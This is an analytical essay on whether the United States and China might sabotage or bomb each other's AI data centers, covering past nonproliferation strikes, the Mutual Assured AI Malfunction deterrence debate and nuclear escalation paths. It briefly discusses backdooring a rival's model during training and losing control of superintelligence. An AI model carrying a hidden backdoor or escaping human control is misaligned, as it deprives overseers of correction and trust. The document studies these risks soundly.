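Since 1981, several governments have used force or sabotage to stop another country from acquiring nuclear weapons. We can compare what the attacker destroyed in each case with how much time it gained.

| Target | What the attack did | Estimated delay | What followed |
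|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor | Disputed | Iraq began a larger, secret weapons program |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor | Syria never rebuilt it | Syria did not retaliate |
| Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet malware broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Iran replaced the machines and enriched more uranium |
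| Three Iranian sites, June 2025 | American and Israeli forces bombed enrichment plants and related facilities | A few months to two years | Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium |

Israel's attack on Osirak kept the reactor from ever operating, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that it made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. The reactor was under international inspection and poorly suited to making material for bombs, and Iraq had no organized weapons program at the time. Saddam Hussein set one up after the attack, with far more money and staff, and hid it so well that inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Without that war, Iraq might have built a bomb within a few years. Defenders of the strike reply that a working reactor would have given Saddam another route to a bomb.

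The attack on Syria worked better. The country had a single reactor, built with North Korean help, and could not easily obtain another. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, and President Bashar al-Assad denied that the building had been a reactor, so he could choose not to retaliate without admitting that he had backed down. Neither the United States nor China depends on one site or a foreign patron for its AI. But if one covertly sabotaged the other's training run, and both governments preferred to treat the failure as an accident, the victim could also avoid retaliating without appearing to back down.

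Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotaging AI. Stuxnet was malware, probably American and Israeli, that made Iranian centrifuges at Natanz break while their operators' screens showed nothing wrong. American officials told The New York Times that it had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka found in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing during the likely period of the attacks. She argued that discovering the malware had helped Iran by alerting it to its weaknesses. An AI developer that discovered sabotage in its training system would also learn where it was vulnerable, so a second attack would probably be harder.

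After the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program, an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade, and after the bombing his inspectors could not confirm where it was. The attackers had excellent intelligence and control of the air, but they couldn't show that they had destroyed the most important material, and AI model weights are far easier to move than uranium.

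The bombing did not settle the conflict either, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Outsiders can't say whether Iran sped up its weapons work between the attacks, partly because Iran had restricted inspections.

None of the victims in these cases could respond with nuclear weapons. The attackers could therefore accept a short delay and plan to strike again if the program recovered, as the United States and Israel did with Iran. Repeated attacks on American or Chinese data centers would be much more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons, and the victim would still be hostile to the attacker when a delay of a few months ended.

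### The options Stokes described

In the CNAS study of August 27, 2026, Jacob Stokes considered how the United States might respond if a "surprise technological breakthrough" put China ahead, including diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options. He wrote that a state that had fallen behind could try sabotage "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

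According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, Stokes preferred cyberattacks to bombing partly because he thought states already accept them to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. That is true of most hacking, which steals information or causes limited disruption. But a government that saw its AI project as vital to national survival might take its sabotage much more seriously.

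He called kinetic attack the "final option". Conventional weapons could destroy data centers, he wrote, but bombing them would cross a threshold that neither the United States nor China had crossed with the other. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons while weighing the danger of a general war.

Theft, by contrast, would restore parity while leaving China with its technology. If China gets AGI first, CNAS wants the United States to be ready to steal or reverse engineer it. Stokes defended this on legal and moral grounds by pointing to China's alleged theft of American technology. He also admitted that American intelligence agencies for decades had not organized themselves to steal technical secrets, so theft is less readily available than its low place on the ladder suggests.

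None of the nine recommendations in the CNAS summary calls for an attack. The simulated crisis, which CNAS calls a "scenario exercise", comes closest. Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on September 3, saying that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the next day that an expert had urged the United States to "consider" strikes, which is a fair summary. Other accounts were less accurate. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's AI incident database, described an option as a proposal. Dir.bg wrote that Stokes had ignored how China would respond, although it also quoted his warning about escalation. Critics still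 had grounds to object, because the Post reported that the options included strikes before China had AGI, and a government that rehearses when to attack is treating an attack as possible.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the newspaper that bombing data centers for their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Chinese media used similar language. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from a nationalist news site in Shanghai, accused CNAS of using a hypothetical technology as grounds for attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. Global Times called talk of such attacks "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the global digital order would face collapse once countries could label one another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids strategic threats. Commentators' anger is poor evidence of what Chinese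 leaders would do after a real attack. But both outlets treated data centers as civilian property on Chinese soil, and neither distinguished, as Stokes did, between sabotage that a victim might tolerate and bombing that it would not.

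## Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

A threat to attack data centers could matter even if nobody carried it out. If the United States and China each expected the other to sabotage any attempt to become the only country with superintelligence, both might decide not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based the concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this reasoning. Critics reply that such threats would make a war over AI more likely.

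### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. If it kept control of the system, it could dominate them. If it lost control, the system could destroy them along with its makers.
2. Rivals can disable the project before it gets that far. Frontier AI needs large, visible data centers, and sabotaging them costs far less than living at the mercy of another state's superintelligence.
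3. Each side understands this.
4. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project has little to gain from an open bid for dominance, so it doesn't make one.

The first step covers both an accident and domination, so reassurance about one isn't enough. If American researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, China could worry less about an accident but would have more reason to fear domination. If the United States made a believable promise never to coerce China, China would still fear an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would have reason to be alarmed if it let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight.

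Oscar Delaney's essay for IAPS suggests why the United States might not dominate China even after gaining a decisive advantage. The United States could defeat China, but China might still be able to destroy some American cities, and a confrontation would use up resources that the United States could invest in its own growth. Washington might therefore leave China alone. But Chinese leaders would then be relying on an American calculation that they could no longer influence.

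### Description or proposal?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers and that governments should work to make it stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred these two claims, and a reader who defended MAIM in the comments under their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

The claim about the present is doubtful. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues for MAIM but only predicts that it will "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies plan to hand AI research over to AI, which MAIM is supposed to discourage. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published their progress toward doing so. No government is known to have sabotaged either company, and no developer is known to have slowed down for fear of sabotage.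 Defenders of MAIM can answer that no project has come close enough to provoke an attack, or that an attack would be secret. Either could be true, but so far there is no public evidence that the deterrent is working.

The case for making MAIM stable depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues reject leaving developers alone, agreeing to a voluntary moratorium, and racing for a national monopoly. They doubt that militaries would voluntarily give up dangerous capabilities, and expect a bid for monopoly to provoke the attacks that MAIM is meant to discourage.

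Delaney shows that whether MAIM is worth the risk of war depends heavily on other beliefs. He compares three futures: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM produces a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one. Someone who expects the safety problem to be manageable, or who strongly objects to sharing the future with the Chinese government, would not.

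A slowdown could also reduce stability. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, MAIM could prolong the most dangerous period by slowing AI down. But a faster race would leave less time to correct a false alarm, and Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that racing encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security.

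### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project |
| Who uses force first | The state that breaks the peace | The state that made the threat |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake | A judgment that a rival is nearing a decisive advantage |
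| Chance that the response works | Very high, because enough weapons survive | Unknown, because nobody has tried it on a frontier AI project |
| What the threat is for | Punishing an attack | Preventing an advance |

Deterrence theorists distinguish between punishment, which threatens consequences that outweigh the benefits of an act, and denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. MAD relies on punishment and MAIM mostly on denial. Karl Mueller notes in his Perry World House chapter that denial works poorly when a country has little to lose by trying, even at bad odds. He is writing about attacks on AI projects, but the point also applies to the projects themselves. American companies are building huge data centers because they expect to make money from them, so a bid for superintelligence may add little to what the country would have spent anyway.

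The difference in who uses force first matters more. Under MAD, a government that is unsure what its rival is doing can usually wait safely because its own weapons will survive, but under MAIM it may lose its chance to act if it waits. Mazarr therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the official response to a threat.

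Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, but they think it is unfair to judge it by MAD's standards. They point out that MAD has survived even though reality has often strained its assumptions, such as that leaders are rational. They add that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can agree on a more durable arrangement. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

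That comparison is discouraging, because the threat of attack did not persuade Iran to give up its enrichment program, and the United States and Israel ended up attacking twice. If the threat failed against the United States or China, the attacker would face a nuclear power.

### When restraint pays

A simple game with invented scores shows what MAIM needs to work. Suppose two states score 5 each if both hold back. A state that races to superintelligence and wins scores 10, and its rival scores 0. If the rival sabotages the race in time, the racer scores 3 because it wasted its investment, and the saboteur scores 4 because it risked retaliation. A state that attacks on a false suspicion also scores 4. The scores in the table are averages over the possible outcomes.

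| What a state believes | Score if it holds back | Score if it acts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival is holding back and would stop 90% of races | 5 | 3.7 from racing | Hold back |
| Its rival is holding back and would stop only 50% of secret races | 5 | 6.5 from racing in secret | Race in secret |
| There is a 10% chance that its rival is racing in secret, and it could still stop half of such races later | 4.7 | 4 from attacking now | Hold back |
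| There is a 50% chance that its rival is racing in secret, and it could still stop half of such races later | 3.5 | 4 from attacking now | Attack |

In the first row, a racer has a 90 percent chance of scoring 3 and a 10 percent chance of scoring 10, which averages 3.7. Racing becomes worthwhile once the chance that the rival stops the racer falls below about 71 percent. In the last row, a state that waits scores 5 if its suspicion was wrong. If the suspicion was right, it has an even chance of scoring 4 or 0. Waiting averages 3.5, which is worse than attacking at once.

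If each state expects the other to stop most races for AI dominance and otherwise hold back, neither can gain by abandoning restraint alone. Poor intelligence undermines this restraint by making secret racing worthwhile and by lowering the level of suspicion that justifies an attack. A state that could stop 90 percent of races should attack early only if it thinks its rival is more than 71 percent likely to be racing. If it could stop only half, the threshold falls to one in three.

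The game also assumes that a state would rather sabotage its rival than submit. If the racer could retaliate so severely that the other state expected to score less than 0 from sabotage, the other state would do nothing, and the racer could count on scoring 10.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr repeats their objection that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it. A threat to sabotage a project near its end therefore gives the state running it a reason to hurry.

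Wildeford and Delaney add that threats of retaliation could deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination, which may never come, rather than risk starting a nuclear war by attacking.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy as proof that a vague threat can deter. But the policy supports the critics at least as well, because if the possibility of nuclear retaliation has kept China from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centers.

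But nuclear threats don't cover every kind of sabotage. Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, thinks there must be a level below which subtle or limited attacks carry little risk of a nuclear response, although neither side knows exactly where it lies. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return may not help either, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI program to destroy a better one. The leading state would then have to threaten something worse, and its rival might doubt that it would go that far.

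For MAIM, this means the most believable threats are also the weakest. A hidden cyberattack is believable but might delay the victim by only weeks. Destroying its largest data centers could set it back a year, but few leaders would order that against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja say that cyber forces need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers. That is good reason to think states will acquire the means for covert sabotage, but it doesn't show that a president or a general secretary would approve an air strike.

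IAPS describes an easier option that might avoid this problem. China could plant malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. If American officials couldn't disprove the claim, they might hesitate to trust the model with military work, and the United States would find it harder to turn its lead into power. A false claim would require no attack, but it would work only until engineers had searched the model well enough to satisfy the military.

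Washington might also mistake a real threat for a bluff. IAPS notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, though gradual escalation could show that it was serious this time. Even then, American leaders might refuse to slow down for fear of looking weak. They would have more reason to compromise if China offered to limit its own program. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably retaliate.

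### Does it matter who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD work and found each one absent or doubtful in MAIM. Besides red lines and visibility, the features include knowing who attacked, being able to strike back, and being confident that the response will succeed.

The objections about attribution and retaliation, that advanced AI could disguise the origin of an attack or become the attacker itself, are partly mistaken. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, by definition, concerns attacks on AI projects, whoever or whatever carries them out. A state that sabotages a rival's training run is not answering an earlier attack, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker or preserve the means to strike back.

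Whether the victim can identify the attacker still affects the risk of war. A saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear punishment and might attack on thin evidence. Mueller points out that the victim can't deter such an attack by threatening to retaliate if it won't know whom to blame. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may not do much damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja only partly answer the objection about effectiveness. They argue that today's data centers and chip supply chains are vulnerable and would take considerable time and effort to protect, but they claim this only for the near term. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay went further and admitted that limited visibility and uncertainty about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

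### Too little to lose, too much to win

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state has little to lose by ignoring the threat, because it loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. In the game, this would raise the sabotaged racer's score from 3 to 5, making racing worthwhile however good the rival was at stopping it.

A state would probably lose more from having its data centers burned down than from holding back together with its rival. It would lose the data centers and its place in the competition, while its rival might still be building. But the threat works only if this difference is large, and for covert sabotage it may be small.

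Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A developer that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if rivals threatened those most strongly. And if it ignored smaller attacks and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". These are real benefits, but the last shouldn't reassure anyone worried about war, because those steps would presumably include the heavier attacks that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

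A larger prize also makes the peace less stable. If winning were worth 100 in the game instead of 10, a state would hold back only if it expected its rival to stop about 98 percent of races. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring nearly unlimited wealth and power might therefore race even if they would probably be stopped. The belief that superintelligence would decide everything makes rivals willing to use sabotage, but it also makes the prize hard to resist.

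Fear of losing control could offset this. Suppose that the makers lose control of the AI in half of the races nobody stops, and that leaders value this outcome at −100, far below defeat. Even with the prize at 100, an unstopped race is then worth 0 on average, and no sensible leader would start one. But if leaders regard losing control as no worse than defeat, the threat of sabotage still deters them only if they expect a 96 percent chance of being stopped. Persuading leaders that an uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe for its makers might restrain them more than threatening sabotage, but it would also give their rivals more reason to attack.

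Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM, and call escalation "unavoidable" if states act rationally and don't cooperate. They say a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaties, but by their own account, mutual fear alone would not keep the peace. Peace would also depend heavily on communication, transparency and inspections.

### A regime that depends on speed

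In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examined a similar arrangement, which they called "Threat of Sabotage". They work at MIRI, which favors building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They think the arrangement's stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on the "breakout time", which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

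The condition can be written as

time to notice + time to act < breakout time.

If China needed four months to detect a secret American project and three more to disable it, the threat of sabotage would fail against any project that could succeed within seven months. States could improve their chances of stopping a project in time by monitoring each other more closely or by dismantling data centers, much as naval powers scrapped warships after the Washington treaty of 1922. But once AI systems could do AI research by themselves, a project might succeed very quickly even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems, and Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that they had.

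The regime would also require AI projects to have enough security to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't spy on or sabotage the projects. Few protections can stop terrorists without also hindering governments. Sabotage may also become harder each time a state uses it, because the victim fixes the weakness that the saboteur exploited.

Barnett and Scher rate the regime's risk of war as high, the same as for an American national project to build superintelligence and higher than under today's light regulation. They rate its risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high for the other two, because development would be slower. These ratings are judgments, but they are notable because MIRI would welcome a slowdown and still doubts this way of getting one. The regime would also do nothing about a risk that both countries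 accepted. For example, Washington and Beijing might trust each other not to seek domination and still rush to build unsafe AI for economic reasons.

### Making attacks pointless instead

By 2026 the RAND critics had developed alternatives. Mazarr calls his "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would make its own projects hard to destroy. Each would also watch the other closely and keep up in AI, so that neither feared a sudden defeat.

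Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM disagree mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects it to come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with long delays while people test discoveries and manufacture products. If so, no single moment would give one state complete dominance, and a state that fell behind could recover. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI doing its own research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Mazarr accepts that his argument would weaken if a single decisive threshold appeared. A promise not to attack would then face the same commitment problem as a promise not to dominate, because the losing state would have a strong reason to break it.

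Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the experience of the Cold War to reach a similar position. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country gets AGI first. Their strategy is based on the idea that a state that can survive a rival's breakthrough doesn't need to prevent it by force. It doesn't limit the pace of AI or aim to win the race.

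Mueller sees little threat in most protective measures because they give their owner hardly any power to attack. This contradicts MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mueller's view is reasonable if AI is one valuable industry among many. But if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a bunker around the project building it would reassure rivals no more than a missile shield would, because it would protect the source of the danger. A state might even attack before its rival finished the bunker. Mueller doubts that it would be easy to keep AI projects vulnerable on purpose. The American AI industry is large and redundant, and private companies own most of it. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict severe enough punishment.

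### Should sabotage be a declared policy?

Supporters of MAIM want the threat to be public. TIME says the United States "must make clear" where it stands on rivals' destabilizing AI projects. A threat can't deter a rival that hasn't heard it, and a government that knows what will provoke an attack is less likely to provoke one by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope international norms will become more tolerant of disrupting a bid for superintelligence. They regard such disruption as self-defense against a state seeking total dominance.

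The legal basis for threatening sabotage is weak. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. A country training an AI model is not about to attack anyone in the ordinary sense, so other governments would probably see the policy as a standing threat of aggression.

A declaration would also change how the rival behaves. If it came with serious preparations that raised the chance of stopping an open race from 60 to 90 percent, the score in the game for racing openly would fall from 5.8 to 3.7, and a rival that had been tempted to race would hold back. But the rival could hide its project. If secrecy cut the chance of being stopped to 50 percent, racing would again be the better choice. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might respond to such a Chinese threat by concealing its progress, hardening its data centers and promising massive retaliation.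 The state that made the threat would then see the same secrecy and defenses it would expect from a rival that was racing.

Accidents would become more dangerous too. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and data centers sometimes catch fire. If Beijing had announced that it would sabotage threatening projects, American officials would have to consider after every serious failure whether China had caused it, and they would have little reason to believe a Chinese denial.

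A public commitment would be hardest to handle in a crisis. Leaders can make a threat more believable by staking their reputation on it, but doing so makes it harder to change their minds. A president who had promised to stop a Chinese breakthrough and then received an uncertain report of one would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and backing down in public. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that constant suspicion of this kind would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

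No state has adopted such a policy, so there is no direct evidence of its effects. On these arguments, adopting a public doctrine of sabotage today would probably make attacks more likely. It would mainly discourage governments from bidding openly for dominance, but open bids are the easiest to detect, and a private warning might be enough to deter them. It would do much less to discourage gradual progress inside private companies, and would give both countries new reasons for secrecy. The case for the doctrine would be stronger if the two governments first agreed on limits and allowed inspections, because each could then expect to catch most violations and would have less reason to act on suspicion alone.

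## How could an attack on data centers lead to nuclear use?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several nuclear powers have come under attack. Bombing a data center might kill only a few dozen people. The fighting would turn nuclear only if leaders made further decisions or lost control of events they had set off.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) sorts the paths to nuclear use by intent. In deliberate escalation, a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. Inadvertent escalation happens when conventional fighting has an effect that its planners didn't foresee, such as convincing the enemy that a nuclear attack is coming. Accidental use happens without any decision by leaders, for instance after a misunderstood order.

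### What the nuclear powers say they would do

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) contains the official texts, which differ sharply on non-nuclear attacks.

| | When the text allows nuclear use | Would an attack on data centers qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2018) | In "extreme circumstances", which can include significant non-nuclear attacks on people, infrastructure or warning systems | Possibly, since the text sets no threshold for "significant" |
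| China (2019, renewed in November 2025) | Only in response to nuclear weapons | No |
| Russia (2024) | Among other cases, after conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, after an attack on infrastructure that its nuclear forces need in order to respond, or on reliable data that a massive air attack has crossed its border | A hack of a civilian site probably would not, but a large air raid might |

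The American text is still current. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new formal review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. In August, he again announced no change to the declared policy, according to *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026). The Biden administration's 2022 review had also left open the option of using nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack, as the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* notes.

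Under the two countries' declared nuclear policies, China would run a greater nuclear risk by bombing American data centers than the United States would by bombing Chinese ones. But American planners couldn't rely completely on China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese strategists have debated whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would count as first use, and a government fighting for its survival might break the promise even if it had meant to keep it.

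China's 2025 paper also says that the country is improving its early warning and "rapid response". Firing on warning of a nuclear attack would be consistent with a policy of no first use if the warning were correct, but if it were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was following that policy.

### Nuclear retaliation for the attack itself

If Chinese drones destroyed the largest American AI campuses, the president would have to be sure that China was responsible, regard the loss as a strategic attack on the country, and decide that conventional retaliation wasn't enough before responding with nuclear weapons. The last of these is the hardest to imagine, because the United States could hit Chinese data centers with conventional weapons. A nuclear attack wouldn't restore the lost computing power, and China would still have weapons to retaliate with.

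A victim that was already behind in AI would have a stronger motive to use nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash warn that a leading state could attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI. If the United States did this to China, Chinese leaders might expect permanent subjugation and have no conventional way to prevent it. They might threaten nuclear use to stop the bombing, despite China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia could justify doing the same more easily, because it could call the attack a critical threat to its sovereignty.

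The risk of nuclear use also depends on the kind of attack. A hidden cyberattack that ruined a training run would kill no one and would leave the victim with a failed project and uncertain evidence. No published doctrine treats such an attack as grounds for nuclear war.

### A conventional war that one side is losing

A limited exchange could grow into a general war before either side considered nuclear weapons, and each government could regard its own moves as measured replies to the other's. If the United States destroyed several Chinese data centers with cruise missiles launched from bombers, China couldn't easily reply in kind, so it might instead hit the bombers' bases on Guam or in Japan. With its troops killed and perhaps an ally attacked, the United States would probably strike the launchers and radars used in the attack. China would then see its defenses failing and might attack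 American ships and satellites.

The losing side might then use one or a few nuclear weapons to frighten the other into stopping. This was NATO's plan for much of the Cold War, when its members expected Soviet forces to overrun Western Europe. More recently, Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Russia gave up the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using any.

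Colby has said he fears this route more than a massive attack on the United States. He described a local conventional war in which one side uses nuclear weapons locally and the fighting escalates from there (Breaking Defense, 2026). He wants to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for such wars (Arms Control Association, 2026). Smaller nuclear options might prevent a war by making an American threat more believable, but they would also make it easier for a president to order the first nuclear strike, in the hope that the other side would respond with an equally small one.

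### When an attack touches nuclear systems

Entanglement means that civilian, conventional and nuclear forces share facilities or networks, so an attack on one affects another. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, described the danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Satellites, radars and communication links often serve both nuclear and conventional operations. An enemy that does not want nuclear war still has good reason to attack them, because doing so weakens the other side's conventional forces. The victim then loses part of its nuclear warning or communications and has to guess why. If it guesses that a nuclear attack is coming, it may disperse its launchers, threaten to use nuclear weapons or use them.

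An attack could lead to nuclear use even if the victim doesn't fear losing its whole arsenal. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) describes a war with Russia in which the United States wrongly concludes that hackers are attacking its early-warning system. American missile defenses use data from that system, so Washington might think Moscow was weakening the defenses before a nuclear attack. American policy explicitly allows a nuclear response to attacks on such systems.

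Cyber operations make this kind of mistake easier. Malware found in a military network may be designed for spying or for destruction, and working out which can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if it can only spy, whoever planted it could use the same access to install destructive malware. Malware can also spread to systems its makers never meant to reach, because they may not know what else is connected to the target.

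For data centers, entanglement matters most in commercial clouds, where one company rents computing power to many customers. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A state that bombed one of these companies' sites to slow AI research might also cut off services that the American military used for logistics or intelligence. Commanders in the Pacific would know only that part of their network had failed during an attack by a nuclear power.

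Schneider argues that the shape of a network determines which kind of escalation an attack on it would encourage.

| | A few large hubs | Many small sites with several links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces share the network | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear forces have their own network | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Hardest to disable, but expensive and inefficient |

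A few large hubs are attractive targets because destroying one does so much damage. If those hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker can be fairly sure of crippling them and may be tempted to strike first. If conventional forces use them too, an attacker also has reason to hit them in an ordinary war, and may cripple nuclear forces without intending to. With many small sites, an attack does less damage, but the system becomes so complicated that operators may not understand a failure. These are hypotheses from network theory, and Schneider doesn't test them against past attacks.

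Large cloud data centers resemble the shared hubs in the upper left of the table. Schneider warns that moving intelligence to the cloud concentrates data on both nuclear and conventional threats in a few places. But a state that wanted to slow AI research wouldn't necessarily hit those places. Cloud companies keep secret government work in separate facilities, and the public doesn't know how much of any country's nuclear planning uses them. A campus built to train one company's models may have little connection with the military. Hitting it would probably leave the victim's nuclear forces working, so the most likely harm is that the victim's leaders would misread the attack.

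If American forces came to depend on a company's AI models to track missiles, the company's data centers would become military sites even if the buildings stayed the same. An attacker using an outdated list of civilian sites could then unintentionally disable part of the American military's missile tracking.

### Firing early for fear of being disarmed

A state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons may use some of them while it still can. Acton thinks it would be more likely to fire a few to terrify the enemy into backing down than to try to disarm the enemy. Rendall and colleagues, writing about superintelligence, note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make a state quick to fire.

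An attack on data centers could make both sides fear a disarming strike. Suppose China plans a strike on American AI and expects retaliation. As a precaution, it moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and fits them with warheads. The United States would see by satellite that China was preparing its nuclear forces, as it might before a nuclear attack, just when explosions began at American data centers. If American forces then went on alert, China's leaders could take that as proof that they had been right to fear a disarming strike.

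Fear of a cyberattack could make matters worse even if none took place. A skillful attack on nuclear command systems might leave no sign until someone tried to launch a missile, so a government may suspect one without evidence, particularly if it believes its rival has far better AI. Acton adds that if a system failed because of age or bad design, its operators would be tempted to blame hackers to protect themselves.

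Schneider considers corrupting data more dangerous than attempting to shut facilities down. A command center that loses power can usually run on a generator. But if its officers discover false information in one data stream, they may stop trusting the others too, and could have to decide within minutes whether an error is the start of an attack.

False information can come from a country's own analysts as well as from an enemy. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the error in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified, and had then used AI to put the finding into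 the standard format of an intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the incident as a near-war between nuclear powers. It may have been one, but the account rests on four anonymous sources, and China might have answered a boarding with protests or a seizure of its own. The incident is still troubling for anyone worried about AI dominance, because an AI-written report that a rival's new model had located a country's submarines would be harder to check than a cargo manifest, which officials could compare with other records.

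Officers have caught such errors before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Schneider notes that, so far, people have tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. But Petrov would have had less reason to dismiss the warning if the United States had already been bombing Soviet laboratories.

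### Nuclear weapons as the means of attack

The most escalatory attacks on AI that IAPS lists are nuclear. The attacker could use tactical nuclear weapons against data centers, or detonate a nuclear weapon high above the target country to disable electronics over a wide area. Either option would make up for China's shortage of conventional weapons that can reach American data centers.

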